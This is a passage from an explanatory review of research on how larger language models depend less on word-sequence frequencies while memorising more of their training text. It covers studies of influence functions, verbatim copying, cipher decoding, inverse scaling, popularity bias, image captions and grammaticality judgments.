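Some answers showed no such change. For simple facts, such as the name of the index used to measure inflation, the top passages often contained the fact at every model size. For famous quotations, they always contained the quotation. Models of all sizes were also sensitive to word order. The researchers invented a president called Zorald Pfaff and tested how much various sentences about him would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". A sentence helped a lot if it put his name after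 the title. If it put his name first, it helped no more than a sentence that merely mentioned him, although a person could complete the phrase after reading either version.

The influence of the passage shown was 0.41 for the small model and 0.08 for the large one in the Natalia example, and 0.68 and 0.13 in the example about trading safety for helpfulness. A large model seems to draw on many passages, each with less influence. But these are selected examples, and judging whether a passage shares an idea with an answer is partly subjective. The researchers also used the same answer for every model. A small model might never have written that answer itself, so it is less surprising that its most influential passages shared a phrase with the answer rather than an idea.

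In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. Documents that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence slope calculations with different numbers, which suggests that the models had learned the procedure. Documents showing how to find a slope, in code or formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one.

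The models relied less on individual documents for mathematics than for facts, and this difference was greater in the larger model, even on questions that both models had answered. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, but this comparison is less useful because the larger model's questions were about more obscure facts.

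We can trust these findings only as far as influence functions find the right passages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that they perform poorly in most settings, partly because of the approximations that large models require. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, devised a stricter test. They trained small models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction, found cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions traced these cases back to the sentences. For cases like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the construction. The best figure was 30% for cases like "The boy hurt himself" and 35% for facts.

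Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it can help a model learn that the pronoun has to match the boy. Sindlinger and colleagues found that such indirect evidence mattered more in the reflexive cases as they increased the training data, though they also used a larger model for the largest amounts. Grosse and colleagues reported a similar trend at a much larger scale. The shift from shared words to shared ideas is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on n-gram counts.

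The shift is also incomplete. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's internal representation of a sentence is closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The representations often did not distinguish the two, and only those in later layers did so more reliably.

### Copying word for word

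To test for copying, researchers give a model the start of a training passage and compare its continuation with the original. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produces the next 32 exactly. A continuation that differs by one comma fails this test, and the paper questions whether such a strict cut-off is a good definition. A common alternative is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts consists of the same words in the same order, even if other words come between them.

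Later papers cite a 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues for the finding that larger models memorise more, and more recent tests have found the same. For *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in the same conditions. The smaller model reproduced randomly chosen passages exactly so rarely that they compared the two with the overlap measure ROUGE-L instead, and the smaller model scored lower on that too. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that memorisation also increases slightly with size in reward models, which developers train to score answers according to people's preferences.

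*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) has the most detailed results. It compares three sizes of Llama 2 by how much of various books they can reproduce. Larger models could reproduce more passages, and they gave much higher probability to the passages that all three sizes could reproduce. A larger model sometimes reproduced exactly a passage that a smaller model got nearly right.

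A modest improvement in prediction can greatly increase copying. If a model gives each correct token in a passage a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing 32 correct tokens in a row is 0.9³², or about 3%. At 0.99, the chance is about 72%.

Repetition in the training data matters as well as model size. *Hubble* (2025), which built a set of models for studying memorisation, inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training text. The models began to prefer the inserted version after as few as four copies.

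Larger models can memorise more text, but developers can prevent much of this by changing how they train them. The *Apertus* (2025) models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective. The model never has to predict those tokens, so it is less likely to learn the passage word for word. Researchers put passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times, but neither model reproduced them any better than unrelated Gutenberg texts.

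### How much of the generated text is new

A model that can recite a passage when given its opening might still rarely copy in normal use. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) therefore had eight Pythia models write without a prompt and searched the whole Pile for matches. For each token, they recorded the length of the longest sequence ending there that also occurs in the Pile.

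They illustrate the measure with letters, using "lloyd" as the generated text and "hello" and "world" as the corpus. The longest matches ending at each letter are "l", "ll", "llo", nothing (the corpus has no "y") and "d". Their lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the average is 1.4. For 500 documents of 1,000 tokens from each model, the averages were:

| Text | Average length of match (tokens) |
|---|---|
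| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 4.18 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 4.07 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.61 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 5.07 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 5.22 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 5.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 5.32 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 6.19 |
| People, writing after the Pile was collected | 4.74 |

Larger models overlapped more with their training text. The three smallest overlapped with it less than people do, and the other five overlapped more. On this measure, then, models first became more like human writing as they grew, and then exceeded the human level of overlap.

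The averages are sensitive to a few long matches. The 12-billion-parameter model's longest match was 376 tokens, which adds 1 + 2 + … + 376, or 70,876, to a total taken over 500,000 tokens and raises the average by 0.14. A small number of such matches could explain much of the jump from 5.32 to 6.19. Many of the long matches were software licences and standard lines of code, one of which occurs 213,000 times in the Pile. Still, the share of sequences that were new also fell with model size at every length the researchers plotted, so the averages aren't the only evidence for the trend.

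The method of choosing tokens affected the average match more than the model's size did. Merrill and colleagues normally drew each token according to its probability. Halving a setting called the temperature, which makes a model favour probable tokens more strongly, raised the largest model's average match from 6.19 to 14.22.

An earlier study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), found that small models wrote fewer new word pairs than people did, but more new sequences of over six words. The largest Pythia model showed the opposite pattern. Of its two-token sequences, 8% were new, compared with 5% of people's, while 93% of its ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% of people's. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and training corpora may explain the difference.

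Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, partly disagree with them about the effect of model size. They argue that new text is worth little if it is bad, so they combined the share of new sequences with a quality score from GPT-4o. On this measure, larger models mostly did better at finishing stories, writing lines of poetry and solving practical problems with household objects. The gain came mainly from higher quality scores. Between OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the share of new sequences changed by only about 3% on stories and practical problems, in opposite directions, but rose by 20% on poetry.

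Padmakumar and colleagues also tested the two largest Pythia models, between which Merrill and colleagues had found the biggest increase in overlap. They found slightly less overlap in the larger one. The share of six-word sequences that were new rose from 0.757 in the smaller model to 0.767 in the larger on stories, from 0.705 to 0.750 on poetry, and from 0.863 to 0.866 on practical problems.

The difference in set-up probably explains this. A model that writes without a prompt can start writing a software licence, but one prompted with five examples of poetry is unlikely to. Sequences of four to six words also reveal little about long copied passages. The finding that larger models write less original text may therefore apply to unprompted text but not to a specific creative task.

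### How a model can do both

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* opens with "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." A model that followed two-word counts would probably continue "family is" with a common word such as "a" or "not". To recite the sentence, a model has to give "unhappy" most of the probability, which it can do only by using earlier words to tell this context from others that end the same way. The same ability lets a model answer "yellow" after "most bananas are", even though "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". More capacity can improve both recitation and answers of this kind.

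The tests also use different text. Michaelov and colleagues removed every sentence that appeared in the training data, so their results exclude most copying. Tests of copying use only passages from the training data. As a model grows, it can rely less on counts of short word sequences in new sentences and still recite more of its training passages, and an average over ordinary sentences would barely show the extra recitation.

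Copying can help a model predict held-out text. Merrill and colleagues found that 25% of the documents in the Pile's held-out validation set share a run of at least 50 tokens with the training set. When a model correctly completes a licence notice that appears in both sets, it is copying its training text and predicting held-out text at the same time. Part of a larger model's lower loss may therefore come from passages it has stored.

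## Where frequency in the text still decides the answer

As models grow, their predictions in ordinary sentences depend less on how often short word sequences occur in the training text, and they recite more of that text. Neither change guarantees a right answer when the usual wording points to a wrong one. On several tests of such conflicts, larger models have often done no better than smaller ones, or even worse. The evidence is uneven, and most of the models tested are now old. The failures also have different causes, since some of the information models need is rare in their training text and some is missing from it.

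### Right answers that are unlikely sentences

A coded message has one correct decoding, however rare the decoded sentence is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Others" and "otters" differ by one letter, as do their encoded forms, "bguref" and "bggref". When the encoded sentence mentioned the need to "collaborate with otters for sustainable impact", GPT-4 replaced "otters" with the more common word "others".

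This sentence and others like it were made by replacing one word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling. Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of high-probability sentences and 13% of low-probability ones, although the encoded versions were about equally probable.

A rule from probability theory shows how this can happen:

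```
p(answer given cipher text)  ∝  p(cipher text given answer) × p(answer)
```

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the cipher text, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of writing. Suppose a model that decodes imperfectly finds that "otters" fits 100 times better, but "others" is 1,000 times more likely after "collaborate with". The model will then give "others" ten times the probability of "otters". If the model decoded perfectly, "others" would not fit at all, and how likely it is after "collaborate with" would make no difference.

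GPT-4 did much worse with a shift of ten letters, and its answers there often had little to do with the cipher text. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The rule predicts such answers when the first factor carries almost no information.

How common the task is matters too. GPT-4 did much better on common versions of simple tasks than on rare ones:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
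|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculate | 9/5 × x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |

For sorting, the researchers had a good check on whether the rare versions are simply harder. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

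The study shows that the frequency of an answer or task still mattered in one of the largest models of 2023. It did not compare a series of model sizes, so it does not show whether frequency mattered less in that model than in small ones.

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47%, close to GPT-4's best result, for the least probable.

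The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed with o1-preview. In joining letters, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, although it used far more tokens for the rare one. A gap reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". The improvement over GPT-4 can't be credited to scale, because OpenAI had also changed the training method.

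Reasoning in steps may even introduce a preference for likely answers, if a model rejects correct work because the result looks odd. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an example in which DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a shifted message correctly but kept questioning its answer because it "does not make sense in English". This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically written instructions improved decoding more for uncommon shifts than for common ones, which suggests the models tested still had more to gain on the uncommon ones.

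All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program to shift the letters.

### Famous phrases with a new ending

Larger models memorise more text, so they might do worse when an instruction conflicts with a memorised phrase. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues provide some of the best-known evidence in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11.

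In one winner, Memo Trap, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" as a quote that ends in the word "heavy". It passes if it gives "heavy" more probability than "fonder". Accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. In another winner, Redefine, the prompt sets π equal to 462 and the model must give its first digit. In every family, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

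McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. In two model families, it made the trend worse on Resisting Correction, a task that asks a model to copy a sentence containing a mistake, such as a typo.

The contest rewarded entrants for finding inverse scaling, so the winning tasks don't show how common it is. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) ran these tasks on eight Pythia models and found that even these did not all behave the same way. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell with model size and with further training, and it fell faster during training in larger models. But larger models were better at copying sentences that contained mistakes, and only the largest, with 12 billion parameters, got worse at this task late in training.

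The trend can also reverse at larger sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. As size increased, performance still declined on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

Their explanation is that each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. On Memo Trap, for instance, the easier task is to complete the famous quote. A small model can do neither task and scores near chance. A medium-sized model can complete the quote but does not reliably follow the instruction, so it scores worse. A large enough model can do both. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

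A U shape does not mean that a model has solved the task. The recovery on Memo Trap was slight, and the largest PaLM model still scored below chance. With only four model sizes, a U shape can depend on a single model's score.

Adding one worked example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat trends. When the example also included reasoning steps, accuracy on Memo Trap improved for all models with at least 8 billion parameters. As with the colour test, a poor score without examples can therefore understate what a model can do. The newest model in these studies is GPT-4, so they don't show how models from 2025 or 2026 would do on the same tasks.

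### "Few postmen carry mail"

A single word can also make a familiar association false. "Postmen carry" suggests "mail", but "few postmen carry mail" is false. In 2022, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on this with 120 phrases from an earlier experiment on human readers. After "few postmen carry", they counted a model as correct if it gave an odd word such as "oil" more probability than "mail". Larger models did worse, so understanding of "few" appeared to decline with scale, a pattern called inverse scaling.

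Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed these results for models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and disagreed. Leaving out "few" produced almost the same curve. The test had mainly measured how strongly a model associates postmen with mail, and that association gets stronger in larger models.

Gupta instead kept the last word the same and changed the first. "Mail" should be less probable after "few postmen carry" than after "most postmen carry", and "oil" should be more probable. Larger models did better on this test, but the largest GPT-3 model was right only about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This fits the finding that a GPT-3 model of the same size named an object's typical colour much less often after "few" than after "most". In another of Gupta's tests, larger models did worse with "most", so whether larger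 models do better or worse depends heavily on the scoring.

A model that prefers "mail" after "few postmen carry" may also be making a good prediction of the text. Someone who starts a sentence this way is probably writing about mail, and "oil" would be a strange ending, even though the sentence would be true. The original scoring counts "mail" as an error, so it may penalise a model for predicting text well.

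### Popular wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose a wrong answer because it is better known than the right one. They took 12,210 questions from four existing collections and had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each question. They measured an answer's popularity by the views of its Wikipedia page from 2015 to 2024, scaled so that the most popular option in each question scored 1.

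Each question appeared in six versions with different sets of options. The main contrast is between "Popular Trap", where all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, and "Reverse Control", where all three are less popular. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois, who had a popularity score of 1, over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, who had a score of 0.356.

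The main measure of bias is a rank correlation, ρ, between whether a model's choice is right and how popular that choice is. It is negative when the wrong choices tend to be more popular than the right ones. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on Popular Trap. Accuracy rose from 37.4% to 57.8%, but ρ stayed between about −0.82 and −0.89. They concluded that greater size does not reduce the bias. The correlation was weaker, at −0.41 to −0.65, for frontier and reasoning models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

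But a strongly negative ρ is largely built into Popular Trap, where every wrong option is more popular than the right answer. Suppose this also holds between questions, so that every right answer in the test is less popular than every wrong option, and that no two choices tie. A model with accuracy a then gets

```
ρ = −√(3a(1 − a))
```

whatever its reasons for choosing. Random guessing, with an accuracy of 25%, gives −0.75. Accuracies of 37.4% and 57.8% give −0.84 and −0.86. Real popularity scores contain ties and overlap between questions, so the formula is only approximate. Still, it predicts a nearly flat ρ for Qwen2.5 even if popularity had no effect on the models' choices.

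Accuracy is a better measure, and popular wrong options hardly changed it. Averaged over 22 open models and the four collections, it was 43.8% with popular wrong options (Popular Trap), 43.3% with unpopular ones (Reverse Control) and 42.5% with randomly chosen ones. Popularity may still have had some effect. The researchers point out that very famous names can be easy to rule out because they don't fit the question, which would offset any attraction to them. Some Reverse Control questions also used random wrong options because there were too few unpopular ones.

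Another version of the questions gives some evidence of a modest preference for popular names. The correct answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the correct answer 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each. However, the researchers analyzed the effect of model size only for Popular Trap.

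The figures for frontier models contain an inconsistency. The right answer in Popular Trap is always the least popular option, so it is never in the more popular half. Yet the table lists Claude 4.5 Sonnet as choosing the right answer 58.7% of the time and an option from the more popular half 50.5% of the time, which adds up to more than 100%. Its accuracy was 65.1% when the wrong options were random, so if the 58.7% figure is right, the drop is evidence of popularity bias. As it stands, the study doesn't settle whether the bias shrinks with size.

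### What captions leave out

Models that connect images with text learn partly from captions, which omit much of what anyone can see in a picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of information that captions tend to omit: the relative positions of objects, their number, what happens before or after the scene, and what is not there. For example, people don't caption a photo of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". Like Gordon and Van Durme, Kamath and colleagues explain these omissions with Grice's account of what speakers leave unsaid.

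To estimate how often captions include such information, the researchers searched several collections for words such as "left of", "before" and "not". They then checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "jeans under $25". One of the collections was LAION, which contains about two billion images with captions from the web and is the training data for OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP models learn to match images with captions. Here are the results for five of them and for OpenAI's o1:

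| Information | Share of LAION captions | Accuracy of five OpenCLIP models | Chance | Accuracy of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26.0–30.6% | 25% | 97.6% |
| Absence (negation) | 0.1% | 11.5–13.2% | 25% | 64.7% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52.0–59.0% | 50% | 97.0% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43.4–64.1% | 11.1% | 88.2% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

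The researchers also plotted scaling curves for 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and amount of training. More computation did not improve performance on position or on "before" and "after". It helped very slightly with negation, where the error rate stayed at about 87%. It clearly helped with counting, but the researchers estimated that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

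The paper's title is broader than these curves support, because they cover only one type of model. Qwen2-VL, with just 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3% on position, and o1 did well on everything except negation. These results show that a model can learn these skills, but the makers of both models have not fully disclosed their training data, so the success might come from better data, other differences in training, or both.

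OpenCLIP's training method may be part of the problem. During training, a model has to pick out an image's caption from a batch of captions. It can usually do this by recognising the objects in the image, so it gains little from learning "left of" or "not", even when a caption includes them. On negation, the OpenCLIP models tended to answer correctly only when they had failed to recognise the object's attribute. They were apparently ignoring "not", which explains how they could score below chance.

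### Rare information and missing information

Reporting bias affects both colours and captions, but scale helps more with colours. Some writers do say what colour most bananas are, and a larger model can learn it from them because it is true of bananas in general. Kamath and colleagues add that colours look much the same on different objects. Seeing black shoes helps a model recognise a black horse, whereas a scene before a game looks very different from one before an exam.

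You can't tell from the caption "a cat and a dog" which animal is on the left. Probably no other text describes that particular photo, so a larger model can't recover the answer from text either. By contrast, reverse alphabetical order is rare in text but follows a rule that a better model can learn and apply to any list.

LAION as a whole lies between these cases. Almost none of its captions include information about position, but even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million. We can't tell from the scaling curves whether OpenCLIP models needed more such captions or a training method that made them use the ones they had.

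An easy way to get more information about number, position, absence and time into captions is to ask for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions from an older captioning project, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the researchers asked for all four kinds of information, these shares rose to 52% and 44%. Asking only for longer captions produced more about number and position, but nothing about absence or time.

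They also tested whether such information improves a model, though only for counting and with examples from an existing dataset. They further trained LLaVA-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter model, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it to only 50.7%.

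## Sentence completions and judgments of acceptability

Researchers can also compare models with people by asking people which word comes next or how natural a sentence sounds. On both measures, larger models are closer to people than smaller ones and less tied to the frequencies of words and short phrases. Most of the improvement comes below about a billion parameters. Researchers still disagree about how human-like the largest models' judgments of grammar are, because the results depend on how the models are tested.

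### Completing a sentence

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's completions of 3,085 unfinished sentences with the probabilities from Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At least 100 people supplied a word for each sentence, enough to estimate cloze probabilities. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp. If an answer consisted of several tokens, Jacobs and Grobol used the model's probability for the first.

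An earlier version of the study, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), lists some of the models' top completions. The 70-million-parameter model ranked "lot" first, presumably because "a lot" is a common phrase. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five were "swarm", "bee", "colony" and two word fragments, probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

Larger models generally ranked people's answers in an order closer to the human one. The best rank correlation was about 0.48, for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on text with duplicates removed. As models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, their correlation with counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Michaelov and colleagues had found a similar shift in ordinary sentences.

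These two trends are easier to interpret than those for colours because people's completions correlate only weakly with the counts, at 0.18 for the five-word scores and 0.01 for plain word frequency. The counts can therefore explain little of a model's resemblance to people. Jacobs and Grobol also report overall correlations of 0.375 between the models and people and 0.483 between the models and the counts. Holding the counts constant, with the formula used earlier for colours, lowers the correlation between the models and people only to about 0.34. However, Wikipedia is a small part of these models' training text, so the true influence of the counts may be larger.

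Even the best model gave too little probability to the answers people were likely to give. Words that three-quarters of people supplied got a probability of only about 0.25. Part of the reason may be that a model's probabilities cover every way the text could continue. "New" could follow "encountering a", but hardly anyone asked to finish the sentence would say it. When Jacobs and Grobol counted only the words people had given and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the shortfall disappeared for the most popular answers but remained for most others. The order of the answers was often wrong too. In the 2024 version, the 160-million-parameter model put people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

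Jacobs and Grobol also conclude that larger models are closer to people in the meanings of the words they choose, but the evidence is weak. In one test, they found each word's 20 nearest neighbours in meaning, once using the contexts where a model supplied the word and once using those where people did. The two sets of neighbours overlapped by 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With smaller sets of neighbours, size made no significant difference.

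The study also leaves out Pythia's two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. In the 2024 version, the correlation with people rose much more slowly above 410 million parameters, so the larger models may not do much better.

### Turning a probability into a rating

Linguists often ask people to rate how acceptable a sentence sounds, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. People rate "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" far above average and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" far below. To get a comparable score from a model, researchers start with the probability it assigns to the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. They usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

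This number falls with every extra token, and it falls further if the token is rare. People's ratings depend much less on either. "The ocelot slept" is as acceptable as "The cat slept", although almost any model will find it less probable. Researchers therefore correct for length and word frequency. The usual correction is called SLOR. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, proposed a more flexible one called MORCELA:

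```
SLOR     =  (p − u) / ℓ

MORCELA  =  (p − βu + γ) / ℓ
```

Here p is the model's log-probability for the sentence, u is the sum of its tokens' log frequencies, and ℓ is its length in tokens. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. MORCELA instead fits β and γ to people's ratings separately for each model.

To see what β measures, suppose two sentences have the same length and are equally acceptable, but one has rarer words, which makes its u lower by 20. If a model's p is also lower by 20, setting β to 1 cancels the difference. A better model might use the context to predict some of the rare words, so that its p is lower by only 13. The right β is then 0.65, and SLOR would wrongly give the sentence with rarer words a higher acceptability score.

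The other setting, γ, raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones. It was positive for every model, so dividing by length alone overcorrects, probably because the first few words of a sentence are the hardest to predict and make up a larger share of a short sentence.

Tjuatja and colleagues used ratings of 1,450 sentences from articles in a linguistics journal. The sentences came in pairs, one acceptable and one not, that were equally plausible in meaning. These are the results for Pythia:

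| Parameters | Best β | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.892 | 0.375 |
| 70 million | 0.896 | 0.457 |
| 160 million | 0.830 | 0.569 |
| 410 million | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| 1 billion | 0.699 | 0.645 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.695 | 0.643 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.672 | 0.648 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| 12 billion | 0.645 | 0.664 |

Larger models need less correction for word frequency and agree better with people, but most of the gain comes before 1 billion parameters. In Meta's OPT family, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.606 at 125 million parameters to 0.653 at 30 billion, while β, the correction for word frequency, fell from 0.743 to 0.611. Even the largest model's correlation is well below 0.860, the correlation between the average ratings of two randomly chosen groups of people.

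Whether larger models predict people's ratings better depends on the correction used. With SLOR, the squared error was almost the same for Pythia at 410 million parameters (677.4) as at 12 billion (677.6). With MORCELA, it fell from 525.1 to 498.8.

Tjuatja and colleagues also measured how well each Pythia model predicted rare words in held-out text. The models that did this better generally had a lower β and agreed more with people's ratings. Better prediction of rare words seems to make a model worse at predicting reading times.

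Size may matter less for particular constructions. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) tests questions about part of a joined phrase. People find some of these questions natural ("What did she go out and buy?") and others odd. Models' preferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, and the models with strong correlations included three with about half a billion parameters or fewer.

### The dispute over grammar

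Asking a chatbot directly is a simpler way to get its judgment. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two GPT-3 models (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, repeating the question ten times per sentence. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half were correct. Each of 80 people answered the same question about the ten sentences for one construction, also ten times per sentence.

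The models were right 57% of the time, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. They said yes to 75% of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When asked about the same sentence again, a model changed its answer about 22% of the time. People were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers about them less often. The researchers concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones the way people can.

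Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests more than grammar, since it also tests understanding of the phrase "grammatically correct". They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammar being tested, and checked which of the two had the higher probability. Davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability almost every time, except with centre embedding, as in "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. People scored 47.1% on this construction, no better than chance.

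People were also less likely to accept a sentence the more surprising it was, by the model's probabilities, compared with its partner. The correlations were −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Some participants disagreed with the answer key. For instance, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical.

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, replied that people can judge a sentence without seeing a partner, so models should have to do the same. They looked for the surprisal cut-off that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Even the best cut-off did little better than chance:

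| Method | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about one sentence | 59% | 56% |
| Measure one sentence, with the best cut-off | 60% | 58% |
| Measure a pair of sentences | near 100%, except for centre embedding | near 100%, except for centre embedding |

They repeated the analysis on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and two sets of sentences, and the accuracies were all between 55% and 61%. In this comparison, accuracy depended mainly on whether there was a second sentence to compare with. Measuring a model instead of prompting it made little difference by itself.

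### Why a cut-off fails

The cut-off test uses uncorrected surprisal, so a long grammatical sentence can easily score worse than a short ungrammatical one. Leivada and colleagues also tried dividing surprisal by sentence length, which did slightly worse, but they did not correct for word frequency.

No correction of this kind would be enough, according to Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In their account, a writer has a message in mind, which has probability P(m), and makes a grammatical error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, then roughly

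```
P(grammatical sentence)      =  P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(version with one error)    =  P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K
```

The two sentences in a pair share a message, so the message's probability cancels out, and the grammatical sentence is K/ε times more probable. If ε is 1/100 and K is 10, that is 1,000 times. But if a second message is a million times more common than the first, its ungrammatical version is 1,000 times more probable than the first message's grammatical version. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people usually write about one moon. A perfect predictor of text would also rank some ungrammatical sentences above grammatical ones, so a model may have learned grammar even if no probability cut-off separates the two.

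This account also predicts that the two log-probabilities in a pair will rise and fall together, and that the difference between them will match the difference in people's ratings. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and also confirmed that the log-probabilities of unpaired sentences overlap.

Their argument answers the objection about overlap, but it doesn't show that a model can judge whether a single sentence is acceptable, as people can. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for this ability in the numbers that a model computes on the way to its prediction. They took 50,000 ordinary English sentences, corrupted a copy of each by adding, deleting or shuffling tokens, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to tell the originals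 from the corrupted copies. They then tested the probe on sentences that people had judged.

The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the sentences' probabilities did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it had picked up something closer to grammar than to likelihood. It also worked to some extent in six other languages, although its training sentences were all English. Averaging the published scores over those languages gives these figures:

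| Model | Parameters | Score from probability | Score from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.58 | 0.71 |

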